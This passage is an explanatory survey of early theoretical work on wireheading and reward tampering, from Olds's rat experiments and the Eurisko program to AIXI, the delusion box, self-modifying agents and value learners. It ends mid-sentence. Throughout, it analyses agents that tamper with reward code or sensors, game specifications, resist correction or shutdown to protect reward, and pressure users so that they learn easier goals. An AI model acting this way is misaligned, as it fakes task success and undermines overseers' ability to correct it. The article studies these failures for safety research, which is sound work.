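# Wireheading, the delusion box and value-learning agents: the early theory behind reward tampering

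## What is wireheading, and what kind of agent did the early papers study?

Wireheading means obtaining reward by interfering with the machinery that produces or measures it, instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The idea goes back to experiments on rats with wires in their brains. In artificial intelligence, the worry is that a capable enough program built to maximize a score may find that the easiest way to get a high score is to tamper with the scoring equipment. Between 2011 and 2019, a handful of researchers studied this problem theoretically by describing idealized agents that could alter their own senses, rewards or code, and working out what such agents would do.

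### The rats and the word

The history of wireheading starts at McGill University in Montreal, where Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats will work for an electric current to certain parts of the brain. By James Olds's own account, which Thompson (1999) quotes at length in *James Olds*, the discovery was accidental. One electrode landed in the wrong place, and the rat that carried it kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received a shock. Within a day or so, the experimenters could steer the rat almost anywhere by stimulating its brain after each step in the right direction. They then starved it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at both ends and the current halfway down one arm. The rat ran to the halfway point and never went on to the food.

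In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) let rats step on a pedal to send an electric current into their brains. Without the current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in the most rewarding regions, rats commonly stepped on it 5,000 times an hour, and the highest rate was 7,000. Well-fed rats also endured more painful foot shocks to get the current than hungry rats did to get food.

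Retellings tend to exaggerate these results. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), a survey of wireheading in machines, Yampolskiy writes that the rats lost all interest in food, water, sex and sleep and died early. Olds's 1958 article reports less extreme behavior. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing the pedal for as long as they physically could, but the one whose record Olds printed pressed for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain pressed much more slowly when they had the pedal all day. The experiments still matter for AI because Olds's evidence suggested that the current excites cells that normally respond to food and sex, so a rat could get the signal by pressing the pedal, without eating or mating.

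The word "wirehead" came later, from science fiction. Larry Niven usually gets the credit, for his 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". But a poster in the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed that story and found only "current addiction", and found "wirehead" in another Niven story, "The Defenseless Dead". Writers on AI then borrowed the word. Yampolskiy uses it for any case of triggering a reward system directly instead of acting on the world in the ways that normally earn the reward. He includes people who counterfeit money and students who break into school computers to change their grades.

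### An early machine case

Both of Yampolskiy's historical examples of wireheading by a machine come from one program, Eurisko. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 as a program that would make discoveries by applying rules of thumb, or heuristics, to a stock of concepts. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that each heuristic was itself a concept that the program could edit. Every concept also had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with its usefulness, and a slot for the name of the person or heuristic that had created it. Heuristics could therefore change the scores used to judge them.

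*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that Lenat noticed the Worth of a new heuristic kept climbing even though the heuristic did nothing useful. It searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their creator slots, which made it look responsible for other rules' successes.

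In the second case, which Yampolskiy gives in Lenat's words, Eurisko changed its standards of judgment overnight so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It then did nothing until morning, so it made no errors. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat's remedy was to keep the scoring code separate from the code that Eurisko could modify.

Neither case required foresight. Eurisko produced variations and kept the ones that scored well. The agents in the later papers, however, predict the results of their actions and would find such a trick by planning.

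### What the theorists mean by an agent

In this literature, an agent and its environment take turns. At step $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ (everything the sensors deliver at that step). In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to earn a numerical reward, the environment also returns a reward $r_k$. The record so far, $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2 \ldots$, is called the interaction history.

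A utility function assigns a number to each history, or to each state of the world, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. For a reinforcement learner, the number is the sum of the rewards. Several of the early papers consist largely of trying out other utility functions.

Since the future is uncertain, the agent goes by expected future utility. For each available action it considers everything that might come back, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total. With $h$ for the history so far and the reward folded into the observation $o$, the choice is

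$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid h, a)\, V(hao),$$

where $V(hao)$ is the utility that the agent can expect after that action and that observation if it goes on choosing in the same way.

This leaves open where the probabilities come from. AIXI, a model that Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book, supplies an answer: consider every environment that a computer program could simulate, and give more weight to the shorter programs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, print the rule as

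$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum includes only the programs that would have produced exactly the history in question, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The square brackets contain the rewards from now until the final step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima represent the agent's planning, in which it averages over what the environment might do, chooses the best reply, and repeats this until the final step.

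A toy example shows how the rule works and the problem with it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for every step it spends cleaning, with 100 steps to go. Only two programs fit its history. In the first, which is 3 bits long, opening a panel on the wall does nothing. In the second, which is 5 bits long, the panel gives access to the reward circuit, and each step after opening it earns 10 points. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the probabilities.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Cleaning throughout earns 100 points. Opening the panel takes one step, so the robot then earns 99 points under the first program or 990 under the second, for an expected total of $0.8 \times 99 + 0.2 \times 990 = 277.2$. This is more than 100, so the robot opens the panel, even though it considers the panel four times as likely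 to do nothing as to give access to the circuit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, had made a similar argument before the 2011 papers. Yudkowsky held that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use that channel to train it to do what they wanted. Hutter had also acknowledged in the 2005 book that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". But Hutter expected that AIXI would not hack its reward in most cases, because doing so would probably not help it survive.

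That reply looks weak under the formula itself. The square bracket contains only rewards, so survival counts only where it brings more of them. A hack that shortens the agent's life may reduce its total reward, but one that leaves the agent running, like the panel, greatly increases it.

No computer can run AIXI, because its rule calls for a sum over all programs, including those that run forever without producing an answer, and no general procedure can identify all of those. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper that builds on AIXI, argues that it is still worth studying because "future AI" is an informal idea, and all safety analysis would be hand-waving without a well-defined algorithm to stand in for it. AIXI also helps show whether more intelligence would stop an agent from cheating. A smarter version of a weak program might not cheat, but AIXI is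 already about as good a predictor as theory allows, so if it tampers with its reward channel, making agents more intelligent won't solve the problem.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI is assumed to interact with its environment only through its inputs and outputs, an assumption that no real machine satisfies. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a man, Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, and he never has to think about what his brain is made of. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". They contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same material, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself.

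AIXI is in Alexei's position. It can learn that certain actions sharply increase its rewards, because it treats the equipment that issues them as part of the environment. But it can't represent the possibility that an action will change its own reasoning, because its reasoning isn't part of that environment. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay written partly as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of the model, argues that practical versions would have the same problem. A program that approximated AIXI would run on a physical object, which its surroundings could damage or change in ways the program could not foresee.

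The early papers relax this assumption only in part. They keep most of the mathematics but expose some part of the agent to the world. For example, Ring and Orseau let an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them, using what they called the delusion box. A later term for such agents is "partially embedded". This was a sensible compromise, since nobody had (or has) a full theory of agents like Emmy, and exposing one part is enough to raise the question of what the agent will do with it.

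### Tampering and gaming

Early researchers used "wireheading" loosely. The clearest vocabulary came last, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts with the reward process, which consists of the rule that turns information into a numerical reward, the equipment that gathers the information, and often some way for the user to update the rule. Reward tampering occurs when the agent improperly influences any of these parts.

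Reward tampering has two kinds. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains the rule. In input tampering, which Everitt and colleagues call "RF-input tampering", the agent instead changes the information the rule receives about the world. Specification gaming is a separate problem, in which the agent earns unintended reward without tampering with any part of this process, because somebody wrote the rule badly.

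The cleaning robot can do all of these if its reward rule is more exact. Suppose a program checks the picture from the robot's camera at every step, gives 5 points for each patch of dirt that has disappeared since the last picture, and subtracts 1 point for each patch still in view. The room has ten patches, and the robot can clean one per step. Actually cleaning the room earns 50 points for the dirt removed and loses 45 for the patches still in view along the way, for a total of 5. After that, the clean room earns no more points.

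- The robot edits the program so that it awards 1,000 points per step whatever the picture contains. This is reward-function tampering.
- The robot drapes a cloth over the camera. All ten patches disappear from the picture at once, for 50 points, and the floor is as dirty as before. This is input tampering.
- The robot cleans the room, then spills a patch of dirt and cleans it up, again and again. Each round costs 1 point and earns 5. The camera and the program work exactly as designed, so this is specification gaming.

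In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the agent observes the reward $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^R_t$ is the rule in force at time $t$. The user wants it to receive $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$, where $\Theta^R_*$ is the intended rule. A robot that edits the program changes $\Theta^R_t$, while one that covers the camera leaves the rule unchanged but gives it false information about $S_t$. In the spilled-dirt example, $\Theta^R_t$ was wrong from the start and nobody changed it.

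The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better rule, such as one that rewards a clean floor instead of the removal of dirt, stops the spilling. But even a flawless rule would not solve the problems of the cloth and the edited program.

The definition includes the word "improper" because users often want an agent's behavior to influence the rule, as when they correct it. Everitt and colleagues define improper influence by the conditions under which the user expects the actual rule to match the intended one, typically that the agent leaves the source code and the feedback alone. An agent tampers with the rule when it makes one of those conditions fail. In one of their invented examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes itself an update that always gives it the maximum reward.

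Eurisko fits this scheme fairly well. When it rewrote its standards so that idleness counted as success, it changed the rule. The heuristic that recorded itself as the source of other heuristics' work is closer to input tampering, since the scoring stayed the same but used false records. There is also a case of gaming, from a space-war tournament in which Lenat entered Eurisko. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of crewmen to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit did no harm. This suited Lenat, who wanted to win, but the tournament's directors objected and changed the rules for later years, so whether a trick counts as gaming depends on whose intentions the rule was supposed to express.

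Researchers still use the older term "wireheading" in different ways. Yampolskiy counts sensory illusions as an indirect form of it. Everitt and colleagues apply it mainly to tampering with the reward program or its output, though they note that others have used it for the wider family of problems.

### The papers in order

Three of the founding papers, Dewey's and the two by Orseau and Ring, appeared at the same conference on artificial general intelligence in 2011.

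- 2011: Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Which agents would choose to falsify their own observations?
- 2011: Orseau and Ring, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*. What would an agent do if it could rewrite its own code?
- 2011: Dewey, *Learning What to Value*. Can an agent learn what to value instead of chasing a reward signal?
- 2012: Hibbard, *Model-based Utility Functions*. Does it help to compute utility from the agent's model of the world and not from its senses?
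- 2014: Yampolskiy, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. What forms can wireheading take in machines, and does any proposed remedy work?
- 2019: Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. Which parts of an agent can its own actions corrupt?
- 2021: Everitt and colleagues, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. When does an agent have a reason to tamper with its reward, and which designs remove that reason?

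## Which agents would falsify their observations or rewrite their own code?

A robot could crudely falsify its observations by putting a cloth over its camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave their agents a delusion box, which lets an agent observe whatever it chooses, and asked which kinds of agent would use it. They concluded that three of the four kinds they considered would. In a companion paper, they asked a similar question about agents that can rewrite their own code. The two papers won the AGI conference's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for 2011.

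### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and the box, which stands between that world and the agent's senses. At each step the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives only the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program the agent writes for the box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the world, such as turning a wheel. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. For the robot with the cloth, $d_t$ turns every picture black, but a box could also show it a spotless floor.

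Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its world and thinks a delusion box is as likely to exist as each argument requires. This is a substantial assumption, because Orseau had shown a year earlier that AIXI can stop exploring in some environments, and an agent that stops too early may never find the box. Ring and Orseau also present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems, and some of the arguments are only sketches.

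### Four agents and the box

**The reinforcement learner** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward, added up over a fixed number of future steps. Let $P$ be its probability that a box exists, and $r$ the average reward per step that it expects if it leaves the box alone. Suppose it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, this earns 1 per step, and if not, it earns at worst nothing, so the plan is worth at least $P$. Leaving the box alone earns $r$ per step in a world with a box and at best 1 in a world without one, so it is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

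$$P > Pr + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that expects $r = 0.5$ from honest work will use the box by the time $P$ passes $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. With $r = 0.9$ the threshold rises to $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. The more reward the agent expects from honest work, the stronger the evidence it needs before using the box, but a probability below 1 is enough unless honest work already earns the maximum.

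The agent may switch to delusion at a lower $P$, because the derivation favors honest work as much as possible. It assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward in any world without a box and that a failed attempt at delusion earns nothing. If honest work earned $r$ in both kinds of world, the agent would switch once $P$ exceeded $r$, which is 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. The cleaning robot opened its panel at a probability of only 0.2, but its hack could earn ten times the honest reward, whereas the cap of 1 limits what this agent can gain by cheating.

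**The goal-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal takes 3 steps, while actually achieving the goal takes 10. If $P$ is the probability that the agent can fake the series with the box, faking it is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$ and doing the work is worth $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. The threshold is this low because the agent discounts delayed rewards so steeply. If faking saved only one step, $P$ would have to exceed one half, and if it saved none, the agent would have no reason to cheat under this argument. In later terminology, this agent's cheating is input tampering, whereas the reinforcement learner overwrites the reward itself.

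**The prediction-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Studying the world can improve its predictions, but a complicated world takes many errors to learn. Each error eliminates at least half of the weight of the environments not yet ruled out, so an ideal predictor that initially gives the true environment a probability of $2^{-50}$ may make about 50 errors before learning it. Learning only that the world contains some kind of box takes fewer errors, perhaps 10 if all such worlds together have a probability of $2^{-10}$. Once the agent is confident that the box exists, it can program it to show the same thing forever and never make another error.

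**The knowledge-seeking agent** has the opposite preference. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all the environments consistent with its history $h$, counted only at a fixed number of steps ahead. The utility therefore rises as observations rule out environments. Suppose the agent starts with eight equally likely environments, all of which contain a delusion box. Three observations of the world that each rule out half of the remaining environments reduce $\rho(h)$ from 1 to 1/8, which raises the utility from −1 to −1/8. If the agent instead uses the box to write its own three observations, they rule out nothing and the utility stays at −1.

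In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau offers the intuition that an agent cannot put new knowledge into the world because it already knows whatever it would put there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, but was not sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will not use the delusion box *consistently*, so it may still do so occasionally. Their argument is for an agent that plans with full knowledge of its true environment, although its utility still measures how much a history would teach somebody who started from the prior $\rho$. They only "expect" an agent that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

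In the MIRI interview, Orseau pointed out another weakness of the 2011 agent, which is that it works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In a random world it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and Orseau conceded that one could well call this self-delusion. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proves that such an agent eventually explores optimally for some ways of weighting the future, but the proof also covers only deterministic worlds. By the time of the interview, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter were finishing a version for random worlds.

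In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard objects that a knowledge-seeking agent's utility function and its way of weighting the future are very specialized, while people will want agents for many different purposes. Even a perfect knowledge seeker would be of little use to someone who wants a clean floor, because it pursues only surprises. Ring and Orseau's conclusion that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited" to implement artificial general intelligence follows only if avoiding delusion matters more than getting any particular job done. Hibbard proposed instead to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

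### When the world can overwrite the agent

The agents described so far risk nothing by using the delusion box, because their code lies outside the environment and nobody can switch them off. Later in the same paper, Ring and Orseau move the code into the inner environment. At each step, the agent now proposes the code it will run next, along with its other outputs, and the environment returns the code that will actually run, which may be different. The agent becomes mortal in the sense that the environment can replace it with a program that no longer pursues its utility.

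For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves the same way, at least in a special case. In that case, the only programs that can run are the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent already knows its environment, and it can see the true reward among its other information even while the box overwrites the reward signal.

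As long as the original code runs, it keeps the box set to a reward of 1. If the world installs the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, just like the survival agent's utility. Since the two agents also look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

This argument depends mainly on the simpleton setting the box to 0. If the replacement program left the box at 1, the reward would stay at its maximum after the original code was replaced, and the agent would have no reason to defend itself. Ring and Orseau think that real reinforcement learners would act like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". That is plausible where the people who want to replace the agent also want to turn off the box, as the owners of a deluded cleaning robot presumably would.

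The other agents face a harder choice, because their delusions hide the world from them. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then start using the delusion box. If the real goal were within reach and not too dangerous, it might pursue that instead. A prediction-seeking agent has to observe the world to notice threats, but every unaltered observation risks a wrong prediction. A knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact to keep choosing good experiments, but Ring and Orseau argue that it does not reduce to a survival agent, because survival alone has no value to it.

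Survival agents are not ideal survivors either. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never takes that action again. If the deletions later stopped, or the action became the only way to learn about some greater danger, the agent would not find out.

Whether an agent tries to survive also depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose it counts every step after its death as a reward of 0. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1, it has reason to stay alive. If 2 is subtracted from every reward, the most it can get per step, even with the delusion box, is −1. It would then do better to die, although the subtraction doesn't change how it ranks the outcomes in which it stays alive.

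### The Simpleton Gambit

The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), gives the environment less power. The environment can read the agent's code but not write it, so only the agent can change it. The paper then introduces the Simpleton Gambit to test whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. The environment offers the agent the highest possible utility if it turns itself into a program that takes the same action for ever.

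LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility-maximizing agent should accept the offer if it believes the offer is genuine, because nothing else could earn more. If the offer is false, the agent gets a poor payoff and can't do anything about it.

Each of the four agents values its intelligence only as a means, so what such a bribe would have to contain depends on how the agent is defined. The reinforcement learner needs only a reward of 1 at every step, which it can collect without being intelligent. The goal seeker needs the world to satisfy its goal at once, after which it has nothing left to gain from intelligence. The prediction seeker would need observations so regular that it never made an error. The knowledge seeker is the hardest to bribe, because the world would have to keep sending it informative observations without any well-chosen experiments on its part, but it should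 also accept if the world could do that.

In the forum post *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch considers a version of the bribe in which the agent's utility function can change over time, and accepting gives the agent a new one that is always at its maximum. An agent that adds up whatever utility it will have at each moment accepts if the future utility outweighs the loss by its present standards. An agent that counts only its final utility always accepts. A commenter proposed an agent that refuses, because it predicts how its later self will behave under the new utility function but judges the results by its present one.

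The refusal protects the agent against Heinisch's bribe, because a new utility function that is always satisfied has no value by the standards of the old one. It may not protect the agent against the original bribe, a real stream of maximum reward, if reward is what the agent already wants.

### Would an agent keep its goal?

The commenter's agent illustrates an older argument. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. For example, a chess program whose goal is to win has no reason to change that goal to losing.

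Jürgen Schmidhuber, another computer scientist, had built a similar safeguard into a design called the Gödel machine. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Orseau told MIRI that the design needed a fuller formal definition and that searching for proofs would take an extremely large amount of computation. Ring and Orseau also note in passing that the design does not protect against the delusion box. If the utility function rewards what appears on the sensors, a proof that the box would increase utility can be valid, and the safeguard would accept it.

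Hibbard formalized Omohundro's argument. Proposition 4 of the 2012 paper concerns an agent that can replace its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Hibbard shows that the agent will not modify itself if it starts with an optimal policy and changes policy only for a strict improvement.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone, and that this holds even for an agent that doesn't know what self-modification does. Such an agent sees no difference between changing its code and leaving it alone, and it leaves the code alone only because Hibbard's tie-breaking rule requires it to.

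To find out what protects an agent's goal, they separate two choices in its design. The first is whether the agent scores the future with its current utility function or with the one it will have by then. The second is whether the agent recognizes that it will act differently after modifying itself.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
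| Hedonistic | The future one | The present one | Changes its goal to something trivial |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | May change itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The modified one | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can submit a command instead of a move and set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step and careless play earns 0.1, and that each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Earning 0.5 at every step is then worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ in total.

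The hedonistic agent values the command at $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and submits it, even in a variant that foresees how its later self will play. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing well, so it values the future at 5 with or without the change. It is therefore indifferent and might submit the command. The realistic agent predicts that its later self would have no incentive to play well and would play carelessly. It values that future at only 1 by its current goal, so it keeps that goal.

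Everitt, Filan and their colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. They call such an agent realistic, and prove that every optimal realistic agent keeps acting well by its original goal, however it chooses between equally good actions. This improves on Hibbard's result because safety depends more on ruling out bad outcomes than on showing that good ones are possible.

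The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how, which a real machine would have to learn. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's choices lead to, so a later version might contain bad instructions for circumstances that should never arise.

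A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function, for the same reason that it refuses to corrupt itself. If they wanted it to learn better values over time, as Dewey proposed, it may prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its built-in exploration if exploring lowers its expected utility.

The 2016 result is also consistent with Ring and Orseau's, because an agent can protect its utility function perfectly and still feed it false observations. Everitt and colleagues say that their result does not stop the chess agent from altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

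In the 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and different co-authors call the design "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. At time $t$ the agent scores each predicted future state $S_k$ with its current reward function, $R(S_k; \Theta^R_t)$, rather than the one that will be in force at time $k$, $R(S_k; \Theta^R_k)$. A cleaning robot built this way would have no reason to edit its program, because its current reward function gives no reward for the edit. It would still drape the cloth over the camera, because the current function rewards that.

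## Can a goal be defined so that false evidence does not satisfy it?

Dewey (2011) and Hibbard (2012) looked for goals that an agent could not satisfy with false evidence, such as the picture from a covered camera. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey computed utility from the agent's whole history, including its actions, while Hibbard computed it from the agent's model of the world. Both ideas work under conditions that later papers specified.

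### Dewey's case against reward

Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner's only goal is to maximize expected reward, so people cannot give it a different goal by rewarding the behavior they want. An agent rewarded for cleaning the floor will clean it only as long as cleaning is the best way to get reward.

Dewey argued that an agent that rewards itself would gather resources to protect its future reward rather than sit idle. Suppose a robot has changed its program to give itself 1 point per step and has a million steps to go. A 1% chance that its owners will switch it off tomorrow lowers its expected total by nearly 10,000 points, so it has a strong reason to reduce that chance, and then to reduce whatever risk remains. Ring and Orseau reached much the same conclusion about deluded agents that can die.

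*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) credits Dewey with the first formal treatment of the alignment problem, which is how to get an agent to act as its user intends. Dewey's treatment consists mostly of three rules for choosing an action.

### Three rules for choosing an action

The reinforcement learner's rule picks the action with the largest expected sum of rewards. Dewey's "observation-utility maximizer" replaces that sum with a fixed utility function $U$ over complete histories. If $h$ is the history so far and $h_m$ a complete history, up to the final step $m$, its rule is

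$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_{h_m} U(h_m)\, P(h_m \mid h, a).$$

Under the reward rule, a number counts as reward wherever it came from. The utility rule has no reward signal for the agent to forge, because the agent applies $U$ to the histories it predicts, which include its own actions. If the robot considers covering its camera, the predicted history contains its arm moving, followed by a run of black pictures. A well-designed $U$ gives that history a low score, so the robot does not cover the camera.

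However, most of the difficulty is in designing $U$ well. If $U$ only adds up the rewards in the history, the utility rule becomes the reward rule, and the agent tampers as before. To avoid this, the designers must know which sequences of actions and observations mean that the floor is really clean. A robot with two possible actions and a one-pixel camera has $4^{100}$ possible histories of 100 steps, so nobody can score them one by one. And if two different worlds would produce the same history, $U$ has to give them the same score.

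Giving AIXI a general utility function also left a mathematical gap, which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) filled. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output partway through, so they predict only the beginning of a history. With rewards, the sum can stop there. With a general utility function, someone has to decide what a broken-off history is worth, and the answer depends on whether it represents the agent's death or only its ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, but their proof doesn't show how to choose a good utility function.

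Dewey's remedy for not knowing $U$ is to let the agent learn it. A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and weights each one by its probability given the complete history:

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_{h_m} P_1(h_m \mid h, a) \sum_{U} U(h_m)\, P_2(U \mid h_m).$$

Here $P_1$ contains the agent's beliefs about the world, and $P_2$ contains its beliefs about which utility function is right.

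The agent takes its weights from the end of the predicted history, which gives it a reason to learn. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose delivering to the right address is worth 1, delivering to the wrong one is worth 0, and checking first subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges the future by its present weights, which are split evenly between the two addresses, delivering to either is worth 0.5, and checking first lowers that to 0.4. If it judges each future by the weights it will have by then, checking first is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.5.

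The same post points out that the inner sum in the value learner's rule depends only on $h_m$, so it is itself a fixed utility function over histories. Any protection against false evidence therefore has to come from $P_2$.

### Can a value learner steer what it learns?

Dewey held that a value learner cannot deliberately raise the probability of a utility function that is easier to satisfy, if its probabilities are well behaved. A small calculation shows what "well behaved" has to mean here.

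Suppose the user wants the agent to collect either rocks or diamonds, and the agent considers both equally likely. Rocks are plentiful, so the best possible score is 10 if the goal is rocks and 2 if it is diamonds. Collecting the wrong one scores 0. If the agent asks the user, gets an honest answer and follows it, its expected score is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$.

It could also pressure the user into saying "rocks". If $P_2$ treats the word "rocks" as proof however the agent obtained it, the agent expects to collect rocks, be certain that rocks are right, and score 10. It therefore prefers pressure to an honest question. But if the agent takes into account that the user would have said "rocks" in either case, the answer tells it nothing, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they were:

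$$P(\text{rocks} \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5.$$

Collecting rocks is then worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, which is no better than collecting them without asking. The agent asks honestly.

The agent that expected 10 held two incompatible beliefs. Under its model of the world, $P_1$, pressure always produces the answer "rocks", but under $P_2$, only a user who wanted rocks would give that answer. Dewey's claim holds if $P_1$ and $P_2$ come from a single joint probability distribution over worlds and goals, and if the agent's actions cannot change the true goal. In that case, the probability the agent expects to assign to a goal after its observations equals the probability it assigns now, whatever it does. The formula for the choice rule allows any $P_1$ and $P_2$, so the designers have to make them consistent.

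Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied agents that manipulate the process by which they get their values. Armstrong calls this "motivated value selection". The paper's example is an agent that doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It considers the two goals equally likely to be right, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths.

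In the "naive" version, the agent judges its future actions by its present values, like the drone that sees no point in checking. It is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death, so it scores one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. Asking leads to either outcome with equal probability, for an average of 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If it instead judged each outcome by the values it would have by then, asking would score $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, and it would ask.

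The problem returns in a "sophisticated" version, where the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it makes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay divided even though it knows what the answer would be, so three deaths are still worth 1.5 and it deliberately avoids asking.

To prevent this, Armstrong requires "conservation of expected ethics", which means that no action can change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. An agent that already knows the answer will be "cake" must value cake now. But conservation on average isn't enough. Suppose the agent doesn't know which product it can make three of, and expects a reliable source to tell it that "the moral one is the hard one". Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, but the agent now expects to score 1 instead of 1.5, so it avoids the source. Armstrong therefore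 requires conservation given any fact the agent might learn, but concedes that this may be too strict to be useful.

The paper also offers a cruder alternative, which compensates the agent for a change of values so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose. The agent then has no reason to resist the change, but it also has no concern for what it will value later. For example, a robot that collects rocks today and will collect diamonds tomorrow would smash every diamond to get one more rock.

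Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, later turned the consistency requirement into a definition. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if

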